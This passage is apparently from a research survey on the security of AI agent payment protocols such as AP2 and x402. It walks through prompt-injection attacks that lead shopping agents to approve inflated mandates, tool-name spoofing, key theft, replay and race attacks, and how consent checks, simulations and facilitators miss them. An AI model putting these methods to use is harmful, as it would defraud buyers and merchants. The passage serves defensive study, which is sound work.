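4. The trusted surface, which shows mandates to the principal, describes one camera with an expected price of $50. It presents the $80 ceiling and the open payee as room for checkout costs. The consent sub-agent has raised no alarm, and the principal approves.
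5. The merchant later signs a checkout for the same camera at $80. The agent signs the closed mandates, which are within the approved limits.

AP2 states amounts in cents, so the changes look like this:

| Part of the draft | What the principal asked for | What the mandate contained | Check that should have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `payment.amount_range` | A maximum of $50 | `min=5000`, `max=8000`, `currency=USD` | The trusted surface compares the maximum with the principal's limit and refuses a higher one |
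| `payment.allowed_payees` | No open choice of payee | Field absent | The trusted surface points out the missing restriction and refuses unless the principal explicitly agrees |

The weakened consent rule needs a separate fix. Aviv and colleagues would put the rule in fixed code outside the model and treat every change to a sub-agent's prompt as a software release that needs approval. They would also let the agent use merchant text as a source for a price or fee, but never as a reason to raise the ceiling.

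The $80 was visible to the principal, who formally authorised it. The failure was that only a language model compared the draft with the original request, and it relied on the merchant's explanation. Having the trusted surface make the comparison helps only if the surface gets the $50 figure from the principal. If the shopping agent supplies that figure, the merchant's text may influence it too.

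The demonstration shows that the attack is possible but gives no success rate. The weakness it exploits may be hard to spot in advance. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner for AP2 systems and tested it on a multi-agent set-up with the same weakness to poisoned catalogue text. None of the scanner's three detection methods found the problem in five runs each.

### One role's request accepted as another's

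In their second demonstration, a camera store and its largest competitor sell through the same payments platform. Shopping agents, merchants' agents and the credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, all reach their tools through one shared layer. The competitor runs a tool server on that layer, which is normal for a merchant there.

The competitor offers a price-quote tool under a name that matches the standard one. The shopping agent searches for tools by name on every connected server, so some of its requests go to the competitor. The competitor returns correct quotes, and nothing seems wrong. But each request contains the transaction and cart identifiers, the amount, and a reference to the principal's means of payment.

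The competitor then calls the credential provider's own tools and attaches a real transaction identifier. The call arrives over a legitimate merchant's channel, and the provider carries it out without checking whether a merchant may use those tools. AP2 puts roles into its signed documents but not into tool calls, so the provider can't determine the caller's role from the call. The credential provider is the confused deputy, and the attack doesn't require deceiving a language model. Both steps are necessary, because the quote requests give the competitor information but no power, and a call to the provider achieves little without a live transaction. Afterwards, the log identifies only the platform.

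Aviv and colleagues propose a fix for each step. The shopping agent ties each tool name to one server at the start of a session and rejects duplicates. Every tool call also carries a signature covering the caller's identity, its role and the transaction, and the credential provider bases its decision on those signed details instead of trusting the channel. This requires a key for every caller and a check at every shared service, and the researchers don't report how much overhead that adds.

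A signed role also has to identify its holder. In another demonstration, a small merchant retrieves the payment token of a rival store's customer from a credential provider that serves both stores. The merchant's account and role are genuine, but the provider files tokens by transaction and doesn't record which store each one belongs to. To prevent this, the signature would have to identify the merchant's store, and the provider would have to record the store for each token and check that the two match.

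### Stolen keys

An attacker who has the signing key doesn't need to trick anyone, because a verifier can't distinguish the attacker's signatures from the principal's. Aviv and colleagues list several ways to get the key: malware on the agent's computer, software that generates guessable keys, and passwords or access keys that developers leave in published code.

Prompt injection is another route, because an agent that can read its own key can be tricked into revealing it. Mao and colleagues therefore recommend that the model only propose payments, while a separate service holds the key and signs only what its spending rules allow. Special hardware or a second signature adds protection, but the delays may be too long for a fast trading agent. Even with these safeguards, a tricked agent can still request a payment within the rules, and some wallet signatures authorize far more than a single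 payment.

An access token is less useful to a thief if it works only for its owner. Standards that restrict tokens this way require the holder to prove that it has a separate key each time it uses the token. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built a system with this protection and found, as they expected, that it did not stop an attacker who could also present the victim's identity.

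### Delegation that can only narrow

Agents often pass parts of a task to sub-agents. A shopping agent might have one sub-agent search, another compare prices and a third pay. If all three have the same credentials, an attacker who fools the search agent with a dishonest review can gain access to the whole wallet. Dantuluri and Sundi found no built-in protection against this in LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen, three popular agent frameworks. In a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could perform all of them with shared credentials, but an average of 1.5 with credentials limited to its task. Both researchers work for a company that sells this kind of control, and the size of the gap depends on the size of their simulation.

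The usual repair is a rule that authority can only shrink as agents pass it on. In the version by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, a grant has a budget *b*, an expiry time *e* and a number *d* that limits how many more times agents can pass it on. A sub-agent's grant must cover the same action and resource and satisfy

*b′ ≤ b*, *e′ ≤ e* and *d′ < d*.

An agent allowed to spend $50 until Friday can let a sub-agent spend $45 until Thursday, but not $60 or for an extra week. *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds that the surrounding software must calculate the sub-agent's narrower limits, because an agent that has been fooled can't be relied on to do it. *Mandato* (2026) applies the same rule to human oversight, so if the first agent needs a person's confirmation, every sub-agent needs it too.

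These conditions aren't quite enough for money. An agent with $50 could give $50 each to three sub-agents, and each grant would pass the test even though the sub-agents could spend $150 together. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore requires that the sub-agents' combined budgets stay within what the parent agent has left. It also requires the system to update the balance in one indivisible step, so that two sub-agents can't claim the same $50 at the same moment. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, reserves each sub-agent's limit from the parent's budget and also deducts the sub-agent's spending from that budget.

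Existing standards each cover part of this, as Dantuluri and Sundi read them:

| Mechanism | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Macaroons, a token format from 2014 | Any holder can add a restriction to a token, and nobody can remove one | Revoking a token is outside the format's scope, and protection against theft is only partial |
| OAuth token exchange | A server replaces an agent's token with a new one that records on whose behalf the agent acts | Narrowing depends on how the operator sets up the server, and a thief can use the new token |
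| Holder-bound tokens | A token works only together with its owner's key | No limit on what the token permits |

Each time a restriction is added to a macaroon, the new signature is a hash of that restriction and the previous signature. The next holder never sees the previous signature, so it can't recover the less restricted token. Dantuluri and Sundi know of no standard that combines narrowing, short lifetimes and holder-binding for a chain of agents, so they built their own.

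The checks are fast. Their check takes about 2.6 microseconds, and Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, report one to two microseconds for a similar system. Writing the first grant is the difficult part. When Tran-Truong and colleagues ran 45 attacks on delegated office tasks, their system blocked all of them if the first grant was carefully limited. Adding a single convenient but unnecessary destination for data let 30 of the 45 succeed. When they instead left out one permission that the tasks needed, the system blocked all 45 legitimate actions. A principal who wants a camera would face the same trade-off in choosing which shops to allow.

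DelegateGuard has another advantage over a simple list of permitted tools: cancelling a grant also cancels everything derived from it. In five tests, a sub-agent tried to finish a task after the user had cancelled it. The list allowed all five attempts, while DelegateGuard stopped them. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* warns that a cancellation may take time to reach a disconnected agent, and recommends short-lived grants for risky actions.

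Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove that if a system checks who is acting, for what purpose and toward which destination, but ignores the content, it must treat harmless and harmful messages to the same permitted destination alike. Their proof concerns leaked data, but a narrow spending grant has the same gap, as in the example of the worthless camera at $49.

### Rules outside the prompt

Limiting an agent's authority does little good if the agent can rewrite the limits. The consent sub-agent's rule was a sentence in a prompt, and an update to that prompt weakened it. Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate is a policy layer between the model and its tools. It checks that the tool and the payee are on lists of allowed ones, that the amount is a real number between zero and a ceiling, and that the call has an identifier that lets the payment service recognise a repeat. It refuses any call that fails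 a check or causes an error.

ScopeGate stopped all 48 attempts in a fixed set of tricks, such as account names with invisible characters. It also stopped all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that received the reason for each refusal and tried again, and it allowed all ten legitimate calls. An earlier version had let through an amount set to "not a number", a special software value that a check for whether the amount exceeds the ceiling doesn't catch. Fixed rules can therefore fail because of errors in the code that applies them. These tests cover one attacking model over 40 rounds.

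Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the rules may come from a model's output, even indirectly, because injected text could change the rules along with the payment. This suits a firm that pays known suppliers, but a shopper who wants the best camera from any shop can't list the payees in advance.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system, AgentCap, is somewhat more flexible because it checks where the agent got the payee. In their banking example, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds, covers one transfer and requires the agent to have permission to check the balance first. The system refuses a payee that appears only in untrusted text, such as a transaction note, but accepts one that the user also named. On two prompt-injection benchmarks, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 with this protection. It reduced the share of users' tasks that agents completed under attack by at most 4.18 percentage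 points.

In both benchmarks, the developers can mark each task's legitimate payees as trusted. In open-ended shopping, the honest seller's details also come from a web page, so the system would have to refuse that seller too, unless the principal confirms the shop or a trusted directory lists it.

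## Can a correct-looking signature allow more than the buyer approved?

Suppose the agent has found the right shop, the price is fair and the mandate matches what the principal wanted. If the agent pays in stablecoins, the wallet must still sign a message for the token's contract on the blockchain. The contract has no access to the mandate. It enforces only the fields in the signed message, and its code determines what those fields allow.

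*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a coffee subscription. A buyer tells an agent to pay a shop called Bean & Byte at most $25 in USDC, on the Base blockchain, by Friday. The wallet then receives a request to sign a permit, a message that lets another address, the spender, draw up to a set amount of the buyer's tokens. The request lists the shop's payout address as the spender, 25 USDC as the amount and Friday as the deadline, so every field matches the buyer's instructions.

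The deadline does less than it appears to. Under Ethereum's *ERC-2612*, the standard for permits, the token contract checks the deadline only when somebody submits the permit. The purchase could then go wrong like this:

1. On Thursday, someone submits the permit. The contract checks the signature and the deadline, and records that the shop's address may draw 25 USDC.
2. The shop never draws the money, perhaps because the order fell through.
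3. Friday passes. The allowance remains, because the contract stored an amount but no end date.
4. A month later, a thief steals the shop's key and sends the buyer's 25 USDC to an address of the thief's choice.

The thief gets at most 25 USDC, and nothing if the shop has already drawn the full amount. The buyer approved a payment to one shop by Friday, but the permit allows a payment to anyone at any time. You et al. propose that the wallet describe the permit as "anyone holding this can send up to 25 USDC to any address, forever". This wording is slightly too strong because anyone can submit the permit, but only the shop's address can draw the money.

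### Authority closure

You et al. judge a signed object by everything it makes possible. They define the authority closure of an object σ, written Auth(σ), as the set of all sequences of transfers out of the buyer's account that an attacker could cause with σ and no other signature from the buyer. The attacker may control the agent, the merchant, the facilitator and the spender, and may choose when to submit the object, submit it repeatedly, or split the amount.

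A mandate *M* can be described in the same terms. It specifies a blockchain, a token, a set of payees *Y*, a cap κ and a period from *t₀* to *t₁*. Let Allowed(*M*) be the set of transfer sequences in which every transfer uses the right blockchain and token, goes to a payee in *Y* and happens between *t₀* and *t₁*, and in which the amounts add up to no more than κ. The signed object respects the mandate if

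*Auth(σ) ⊆ Allowed(M)*.

The signature fails the test if anyone could use it to carry out even one sequence that the buyer did not approve. In the coffee example, *Y* contains only the shop's address, κ is 25 USDC and *t₁* is Friday. The thief's transfer stays within κ but violates both *Y* and *t₁*.

The condition limits what can go wrong but doesn't guarantee that the purchase will be completed. A sequence with no transfers is always in Allowed(*M*), so an object can pass even if the shop never gets paid or never sends the coffee.

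The definition also counts it as a violation if the shop uses its allowance to send the buyer's money straight to the shop's own account at an exchange, because the exchange's address isn't in *Y*. You et al. also tested a relaxed version that treats such a transfer as paying the shop. The coffee permit fails that version too, because its allowance has no end date.

### Why common checks miss the problem

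Wallets and payment services already check what they sign or accept, but You et al. show that three common checks can all approve an object that violates the buyer's mandate.

A wallet can compare the displayed fields with the mandate, but this check fails when similar fields have different effects in different contracts. In the ERC-3009 authorisations that x402 normally uses, the end time is the last moment money can move. The deadline in a permit only limits when the allowance can be created, so the money can still be spent after it passes.

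An x402 facilitator compares the payment with the merchant's stated terms. In the example code in x402's *Exact*, the merchant's server sets both the price and the payment address, so a dishonest merchant can state an inflated amount or a look-alike address, and a payment that matches will pass. This comparison protects the merchant against a bad payment, but the facilitator never receives the buyer's mandate, so it can't check whether the payment stays within what the buyer approved.

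Simulation runs the intended payment on a copy of the blockchain's records and reports how the balances would change. It tests only one of the many sequences of transactions that the signature allows. A permit grants an allowance to spend later, so submitting it changes no balance and its simulation looks harmless. A wallet can catch the permit by also checking for leftover allowances after the simulated payment, but this check misses, for example, an authorisation that stays valid for days after the mandate expires.

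### What each kind of signature allows

Agents may ask a wallet to sign several kinds of object, and the differences between these kinds matter more than the values in their fields. An approval creates the same kind of allowance as a permit, but through a blockchain transaction instead of a signed message.

Permit2 is a shared contract by Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange. A user approves Permit2 once, and it then moves tokens only with further signatures. According to Uniswap's *Signature Transfer*, the basic signature covers the token, a maximum amount, a nonce and a deadline. The spender supplies the recipient. The signature can also cover extra data, called a witness, such as the shop's address.

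A delegation lets another party make payments from a smart account, an account controlled by a program. The delegation is unlimited until the account's owner adds restrictions.

| Signed object | Who can be paid | How much | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | The named recipient | The named amount | At once if the wallet sends it; no expiry if an agent holds the signed transfer |
| Approval | Anyone the spender chooses | The approved amount, which may be unlimited | Until used up or revoked |
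| Permit | Anyone the spender chooses | The signed amount, which may be unlimited | Until used up or revoked |
| ERC-3009 authorisation | The named recipient | The signed amount, once | The signed end time |
| Permit2 signature without a witness | Anyone the spender chooses | Up to the signed maximum, once | The signed deadline |
| Permit2 signature with a witness | The recipient in the witness, if the spender's code enforces it | Up to the signed maximum, once | The signed deadline |
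| Delegation | Anyone, unless a restriction fixes the recipient | Unlimited, unless a restriction caps it | No end, unless a restriction sets one |

You et al. prove that, for the objects they studied, one that can move money respects such a mandate only if it fixes who gets paid, caps the total and limits payment to the mandate's period. Approvals and permits can't do this whatever values they contain, and neither can Permit2 signatures without a witness, so a wallet that strictly enforces the mandate has to refuse them. The exception is an approval or permit that names Permit2 itself as the spender, since Permit2 needs another signature before it moves anything.

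Permit2 verifies that the buyer signed the witness (extra data attached to the payment authorization) but relies on the spender's contract to act on it. The settlement contract that x402 uses pays the address in the witness. A look-alike contract could accept the same kind of signature, ignore the witness and pay someone else.

Delegations leave even more room for mistakes. If a delegation fixes the recipient but also permits approvals, that recipient could receive an allowance and send the money anywhere. Daily limits can also add up to more than the buyer approved. A buyer who approved $25 in total might see "$5 a day" on the wallet screen, which allows $35 over a seven-day mandate.

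The draft standard *ERC-8255* (Salem, 2026) would make every allowance expire after a period set by the token contract. If that period were one day, a permit submitted on Friday would create an allowance that ended on Saturday. This would stop the theft a month later, but the spender could still choose the recipient during that day. It would also help only with tokens that adopt the standard.

### Which of these objects are in use

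By default, x402 uses an ERC-3009 authorisation for USDC, not a permit like the one for coffee. You and colleagues found the same type of authorisation in AP2's sample code for x402 payments. x402 does request approvals and permits in some cases, but with Permit2 as the spender. An agent's wallet would receive a permit like the one for coffee only if the agent made a mistake or followed a dishonest merchant's request.

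How often that happens is unknown. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, examined 26,653 USDC payments on Base between May and November 2026. The sample came from the record of redeemed ERC-3009 authorisations, which doesn't include permits, so it can't show how many agents sign permits.

Criminals have used permits to steal from people for years. *Dissecting Payload-based Transaction Phishing on Ethereum* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) classed 46% of the successful permit transactions it examined as phishing (6,414 of 13,877). Scam Sniffer's *2025 Crypto Phishing Losses Fall 83% to $84 Million* attributes 38% of the money lost in thefts above $1 million in 2025 to permits and Permit2 signatures, including the largest theft, of $6.5 million. These victims signed on fraudulent websites, where the spender was typically a stranger. Comparing the spender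 with the intended payee could have exposed many of those requests, but it wouldn't expose the coffee permit.

### A checker for the whole closure

Closure, a program built by You et al., runs in the wallet just before it signs. From the type and fields of the object to be signed, it works out which blockchain and token are involved, who could receive money, how much in total and during what period. It refuses the object if any of these goes beyond the mandate. If the object depends on a contract that isn't on Closure's list of trusted code, Closure assumes the worst about what the object could allow. For every type of object, the median decision time was at most 12 microseconds.

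To test it, they generated 2,130 signed objects in 13 families, including the kinds in the table above. Some correctly translated a mandate, and others contained a fault, such as a look-alike payee, an extra day of validity or an unlimited allowance. They then ran 62,979 attack programs against the objects on local copies of the payment contracts. Some programs tried to pay a different address, submit an object twice, or use one 30 days after the mandate had expired. For 1,680 objects, at least one program made a transfer that the mandate forbade. No program managed this with the other 450.

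| Check | Violating objects accepted |
|---|---|
| Payee, amount, token and blockchain match the mandate | 570 of 1,680 |
| The same, and the displayed expiry is within the mandate | 295 of 1,680 |
| Allow-list of addresses, with limits on amount and token | 646 of 1,680 |
| Simulation of the intended payment | 840 of 1,680 |
| The same, with a search for leftover allowances | 630 of 1,680 |
| x402 facilitator's check, with honest terms | 120 of 780 |
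| x402 facilitator's check, with terms the merchant wrote | 690 of 780 |
| Closure | 0 of 1,680 |

The facilitator's check has a smaller total because it applies to only some of the objects. Closure also accepted all 450 compliant objects, while the allow-list refused 108 of them.

Two ordinary checks used together, the field-and-expiry check and the allow-list, still let through 265 violating objects. Ninety of these gave the payee an allowance or a Permit2 signature, as in the coffee example. One was a permit for 285.09 USDC under a mandate that expired after about two days. An attack program submitted the permit immediately, then moved the full amount to the attacker's address almost 32 days after the signature. Simulation had also accepted this permit.

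The other 175 fell into three groups. Ninety became valid before the mandate began. Fifty-five exceeded the cap by a few of the token's smallest units, which for USDC are millionths of a dollar. Thirty were pairs of authorisations for one purchase, which an agent might sign when it retries a payment, and a merchant could collect on both. This differs from replay because the buyer signed twice. The allowances and the pairs could cost a buyer the price of a whole purchase, but the 55 overruns would cost almost nothing.

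The researchers chose the faults and generated 30 objects for each applicable combination of fault and family, so the figure of 840 in 1,680 doesn't mean that simulation misses half of bad requests in real use.

The type of object also affects how much a simple mistake costs. USDC amounts have six decimal places, while many other tokens have 18. Software that uses 18 for USDC requests a trillion times too much. A direct transfer of that amount fails because the wallet doesn't hold enough, but an allowance of that amount lets the spender take the entire balance.

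Closure also worked in two small checkouts that used x402's own client software. It allowed a payment of 25 USDC to the approved shop and blocked a payment of the same amount to another payee. In one of the checkouts, it also blocked a payment of 26 USDC to the approved shop, even though the client's own limit was 40 USDC.

### How far to trust the result

The same researchers wrote Closure, the faulty objects and the attack programs, so a possibility they overlooked could be missing from all three. To reduce this risk, they had a standard testing tool generate its own sequences of actions against 71 of the objects. It found forbidden transfers for 49 of the 56 violating objects in that sample and for none that Closure had accepted. It missed the other seven, most of which required an exact second or amount, so its failure to find any new violations is only moderate evidence that there are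 none.

You et al. also prove that Closure never accepts a violating object if the contracts on its trusted list behave as the code indicates and ordinary transfers go through as soon as the wallet sends them. The second assumption can fail because a transfer may wait before the blockchain processes it, so they advise wallets to refuse ordinary transfers when a mandate has a deadline.

Most of the tests used a substitute for the real USDC contract. The companion study partly makes up for this by using contract code copied from Base. In that study, a spender could redirect permits and limited approvals, and draw on them late, under all 300 mandates tested.

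Closure also works only if the mandate is correct and in a form it can use. A mandate might list "Bean & Byte" and "$25.00", but a blockchain payment contains an address and a number of token units. The wallet has to translate the name and price into these using a directory it trusts. If the wallet took the address from the merchant's message instead, Closure would have the same weakness as the facilitator's check. Closure also would not have stopped the $80 camera purchase that Aviv and colleagues demonstrated, because the principal had approved a mandate for $80.

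Neither study tested card payments. The issuer of a restricted card token can check the merchant, amount and expiry before any money moves, so the results for wallet signatures don't apply to card payments.

### A safer signature can look wrong

Even an ERC-3009 authorisation with the right payee, amount and end time leaves open who may submit it. In the companion study's sample, anyone who obtained the signature could have submitted 98.7% of the payments. A stranger couldn't redirect the money, but could submit the payment before the facilitator did, and the merchant would then see a failed settlement for a request the buyer had paid for. A stranger could also delay the payment until the authorisation expired. Half of the authorisations whose fields the researchers could read had about five minutes or more left when someone redeemed them.

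Ethereum's *ERC-3009* includes a type of payment authorization that only the recipient can submit. This works if the merchant submits its own payments, but most x402 merchants leave that to a facilitator. You et al. therefore put a small contract between buyer and merchant. The buyer signs a payment to this contract, using a hash of the mandate's terms as the nonce. The contract accepts the payment only if the chosen facilitator submits it, then checks the terms and passes the exact amount to the merchant in the same transaction. It rejected all 10,800 altered mandates in their tests and adds about $0.00018 to the cost of each payment.

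The wallet screen then becomes harder to interpret. When the researchers made such a request in MetaMask, a widely used wallet, the recipient field showed the intermediate contract's address, and the merchant's address didn't appear. A buyer who had learned to check the payee would have reason to reject this request and sign the coffee permit. You et al. propose that wallets recompute the hash from the mandate and display the merchant and order that the mandate covers.

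## How can one payment authorisation be used twice?

A copy of a signed approval passes the same signature check as the original, so a valid signature doesn't show that the approval is new. A nonce helps only if somebody records it and checks the record before acting. In a typical x402 payment, the USDC contract does this before moving the money, but the web server that sells the data keeps no such record unless its developer added one. Reusing an x402 approval may therefore get the merchant to deliver twice, though the buyer is usually charged only once.

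Who loses depends on the kind of reuse:

| Kind of reuse | Example | Who usually loses |
|---|---|---|
| Someone presents the same payment again | A client attaches one x402 payment to many requests for the same price history | The merchant, who delivers many times for one payment. With a card, the buyer loses if the processor accepts a second charge |
| Someone moves an authorisation to another merchant or resource | A payment for one data set unlocks another | The merchant, if the second data set had restrictions. The buyer, if the authorisation pays for an unwanted order |
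| An agent uses one open mandate for several purchases | The principal allowed one camera, and the agent buys one from each of two shops | The buyer |
| An honest agent tries again after an error | The connection drops, and the agent repeats its request | The merchant, if it delivers twice. The buyer, if the agent signs a second payment after the first has gone through |

*Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) warns that a thief could charge an agent's wallet a second time by resubmitting a stolen x402 payment. This is wrong for ordinary USDC payments, because the contract rejects a nonce that has already been used. The warning fits x402's "upto" scheme better, because the buyer signs a spending cap and the merchant deducts the cost of each call without a separate nonce for each deduction. Ling and colleagues successfully replayed such an authorisation in all ten trials. At one cent per call,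 a $1 cap could pay for up to 99 calls that the buyer never requested.

### The gaps in AP2's first version

The first version of AP2 gave mandates a signature and an expiry time. In February 2026, four eBay researchers found that this left two gaps (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026, *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*). One was that the specification did not require anyone to refuse a mandate that had already been used, so the same mandate could work repeatedly until it expired.

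The specification also did not require a check at the moment of payment that the mandate had reached the right merchant. This matters when many merchants share a payment processor, because requests for all of them arrive at the same place. AP2 mentioned the risk of a mismatch but left the check to whoever ran the system.

Developers log what their agents send and receive to trace faults, and those logs can contain complete mandates. Anyone who already has access to the logs could copy a mandate and replay it without breaking into anything. A mandate can also be sent twice without an attacker, for example when scheduling software gets no reply and sends it again.

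### What version 0.2 requires and what it leaves optional

Version 0.2 binds mandates to purchases much more tightly:

| Protection | Status in version 0.2 |
|---|---|
| The Payment Mandate refers to its checkout | Required |
| The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the latest cart it signed | Required |
| The processor checks that the payment credential belongs to this checkout | Required |
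| A closed mandate contains a hash of the open mandate behind it | Required |
| The agent waits for a rejection receipt before it uses an open mandate again | Required of the agent |
| The credential provider, card network or processor refuses overlapping mandates | Optional |
| An open mandate has the shortest expiry that still allows the task | Recommended |
| A closed Checkout Mandate states when it was created and when it expires | Optional |

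If the merchant and processor follow these rules, nobody can attach the approval for the $45 camera to another cart. The protection is weaker when an agent makes several purchases under one open mandate.

Suppose the principal approves the purchase of one camera for at most $50, from either of two shops, and then leaves the agent to buy it. Injected text causes the agent to buy from both. Each shop receives the open mandate and a valid closed mandate for one camera at $45. Neither shop can see the other's order, so both accept, and the principal pays $90.

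AP2 allows an agent to present an open mandate again only after a receipt shows that the previous attempt failed, and the receipts need protection from tampering by the agent's own language model. But AP2's security document also treats every agent as a potential attacker, so this mandatory rule applies to the party most likely to break it. The credential provider sees both payments and could refuse the second, but the document makes refusal optional ("MAY").

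The AP2 documentation notes that its current rule for matching items doesn't support splitting an open mandate across several checkouts. Any extension that allowed this would have to prevent duplicate orders some other way.

### The zero-trust runtime verifier

Lan and colleagues propose a gateway that every request must pass through on its way to a merchant or payment processor. They call it a zero-trust runtime verifier because it checks each request when it arrives and doesn't rely on the agent's earlier behavior. It works as follows:

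1. **Signature.** The gateway reads the mandate and rejects it if the signature is invalid.
2. **Freshness.** It compares the mandate's timestamp with its own clock and rejects a mandate older than a fixed window, which is 60 seconds in the proposed design.
3. **Context.** It calculates a hash from the details of the live request and compares it with a hash inside the signed mandate. A mandate for one shop fails here if someone presents it at another.
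4. **Single use.** It tries to write the mandate's nonce into a shared register. The write succeeds only if the nonce isn't there yet. The entry disappears after 60 seconds.
5. **Forwarding.** If every check has succeeded, the gateway passes the request on. Otherwise the request goes no further.

The context hash covers at least four values:

*H = SHA-256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope)*,

where ‖ means joining the values together, and scope is the action that the mandate permits.

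The system has to check and record the nonce in one atomic step, with nothing happening in between. If it did these separately, two copies of the same authorisation could arrive together, both pass the check before the nonce was recorded, and both go through.

The researchers tested the design in a simulation with a mock merchant. A baseline that checked only signatures and expiry intercepted none of the attacks, while the full verifier intercepted all of them and rejected no legitimate requests. They also tested the two added checks separately:

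| Checks in addition to signature and expiry | Same mandate, same context | Mandate moved to another context |
|---|---|---|
| None | Missed | Missed |
| Single use only | Stopped | Missed |
| Context only | Missed | Stopped |
| Both | Stopped | Stopped |

The scores of 0% and 100% follow almost directly from the design, since the baseline could not detect a repeat or a wrong shop. The speed measurements are more informative. At 10,000 transactions a second, verification took about 3.8 milliseconds on average. In a separate breakdown, the signature check, which any payment system needs anyway, took about 2.5 milliseconds. The register took about one millisecond and the context check 0.2.

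The register used about 12 MB at its peak, but the experiment lasted only ten seconds. At the same rate, a full 60-second window would hold six times as many nonces and need about 72 MB, which is still modest. If several machines share the work, they need a register that stays consistent across all of them.

A copied mandate could be accepted if its nonce expires from the register too soon. Suppose the agent's clock runs five seconds ahead and the agent uses a mandate immediately. Because the timestamp is five seconds in the future, the gateway would accept the mandate for 65 seconds but delete the nonce after 60. A copy could get through in the last five seconds. Keeping the nonce somewhat longer than the 60-second window would close this gap.

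A 60-second window suits a closed mandate, which the agent signs at checkout, but not an open one that the principal signed days before. To stop the purchase of two cameras, the credential provider would have to keep a record of the open mandate until it expired. Lan and colleagues say that AP2's format need not change, but the verifier still depends on the signer to put a nonce and a context hash into the mandate.

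### Two simultaneous requests in x402

An x402 server that delivers before settlement leaves a gap that a second request can use. On Base, which adds a block about every two seconds, two requests with the same payment might proceed like this (the times are illustrative):

| Time | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The client sends a payment | The client sends a copy of the same payment |
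| 0.1 s | The facilitator finds the nonce unused and approves | The facilitator finds the nonce unused and approves |
| 0.2 s | The server delivers the data | The server delivers the data |
| 2 s | The blockchain moves the money and records the nonce | The blockchain rejects the transfer because the nonce is no longer new |

The blockchain has worked correctly, but the merchant has delivered twice for one payment.

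Li and colleagues sent 1,000 simultaneous copies of one payment to a live x402 service on a test network, where the tokens have no value. In the most successful round, the service fulfilled 248 requests but collected only one payment of $0.001. The unpaid requests were worth about 25 cents, but the same flaw would cost a service far more if each request ran an expensive computation. In local tests, a server that kept no record of past payments fulfilled every copy it received. Adding a record of payment identifiers eliminated the duplicates.

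Ling and colleagues found a much smaller effect on Base's main network, using Coinbase's own facilitator and a merchant they set up themselves. They ran 50 rounds of 20 simultaneous requests. In three rounds (6%), the merchant delivered twice for one payment, and it never delivered more than twice. This result is compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 16%. An attacker could keep trying, though, because a failed attempt costs no more than an ordinary purchase.

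Much of the difference between services comes from whether they deliver before or after the payment settles. Li and colleagues examined three software kits that merchants use to accept x402. Coinbase's TypeScript kit settles before it delivers. A third-party Python kit streams its response before settling. A third-party Rust kit has a fast mode that responds immediately and settles in the background, and a slower mode that waits for settlement. The Python kit and the fast Rust mode delivered once for every copy of the same authorisation, up to the 50 copies tested, while the slower Rust mode delivered only once.

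Some services can't settle the payment before doing the work because they don't know the price until the work is done. Ling and colleagues tested this with an AI service that charged by the amount of text and ran on software from the company Thirdweb. Before starting, the service checked only that the buyer's remaining allowance exceeded a small minimum. The researchers sent 50 simultaneous requests against an allowance of one cent. The service answered all 50, but only four payments settled, leaving almost 98% of the value unpaid. A merchant can avoid this by holding back the answer until the payment settles, or by locking the maximum price in escrow and refunding the unused part.

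A merchant can give away paid content even if nobody replays a payment. Many websites use intermediate servers that save copies of pages to speed up delivery. Li and colleagues paid for one response through such a server, which then gave the saved copy to all 1,000 clients that requested it without paying. When the response included an instruction not to store it, no client received it without paying. None of the three kits added that instruction automatically.

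### Paying for one resource and receiving another

An x402 authorisation has no field identifying what is being bought. If a merchant sells two data sets for one cent each, a payment authorised for one also matches a request for the other. Ling and colleagues signed a payment for one resource and attached it to a request for another at the same price. This worked in all 100 rounds on their test merchant.

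The merchant still receives the right amount, so the harm comes from evading whatever rule separated the two resources. A client might pay for an item in stock and receive one the merchant marked as sold out. It might also use a payment for a public resource to get past an identity check, or pay for a basic service and use one with stricter request limits.

None of Coinbase's four official kits reliably checked that a payment authorisation was for the requested resource. The TypeScript and Python kits compared the payment network but not the resource. The Java kit compared the requested address with an unsigned field that an attacker can edit. The Go kit relied entirely on the facilitator, which has no information about what the client requested.

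Merchants often sell several things at one price. In June 2026, Ling and colleagues went through Coinbase's public directory of x402 services and found equal-priced resources on 331 of 868 hosts (38%). On 91 hosts, a single payment could fit any of at least ten resources. These figures measure exposure and don't show that anyone has exploited it.

An attacker can also combine substitution with the race between simultaneous requests. When Ling and colleagues tested this, 48% of trials delivered a different resource from the one the payment was meant for, and 6% delivered both. They propose adding a hash of the complete web request to the signed message. AP2's checkout hash already does something similar for shopping carts.

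### Fifteen facilitators and 31 vulnerabilities

Most x402 merchants rely on a facilitator to check and settle payments, so a single mistake by a facilitator can affect thousands of sellers. In a July 2026 audit, *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, Wang, Yang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators that accounted for 99% of the transactions they observed. They sent each facilitator altered payments, such as ones with a used nonce or from an empty wallet, and compared its responses with what happened on the blockchain.

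All 15 facilitators broke at least one of the researchers' eight security rules. Fourteen failed to filter out payments that were worthless or could not settle, and 14 failed to repeat the necessary checks just before settlement. In total, the researchers found 49 violations, from which they derived 31 vulnerabilities:

| Vulnerability | Facilitators affected | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
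| Service denial | 15 | Make the facilitator waste fees on failing payments until it can't serve its merchants |
| Free shopping | 12 | Receive goods or data without paying for them |
| Gas abuse | 3 | Make the facilitator pay the blockchain fees for the attacker's own programs |
| Asset theft | 1 | Make the facilitator give away its own funds |

Many of the 31 entries rest on partial evidence rather than a demonstrated attack, because the researchers avoided harming real merchants or exhausting anyone's funds. They demonstrated two of the 12 free-shopping cases from start to finish.

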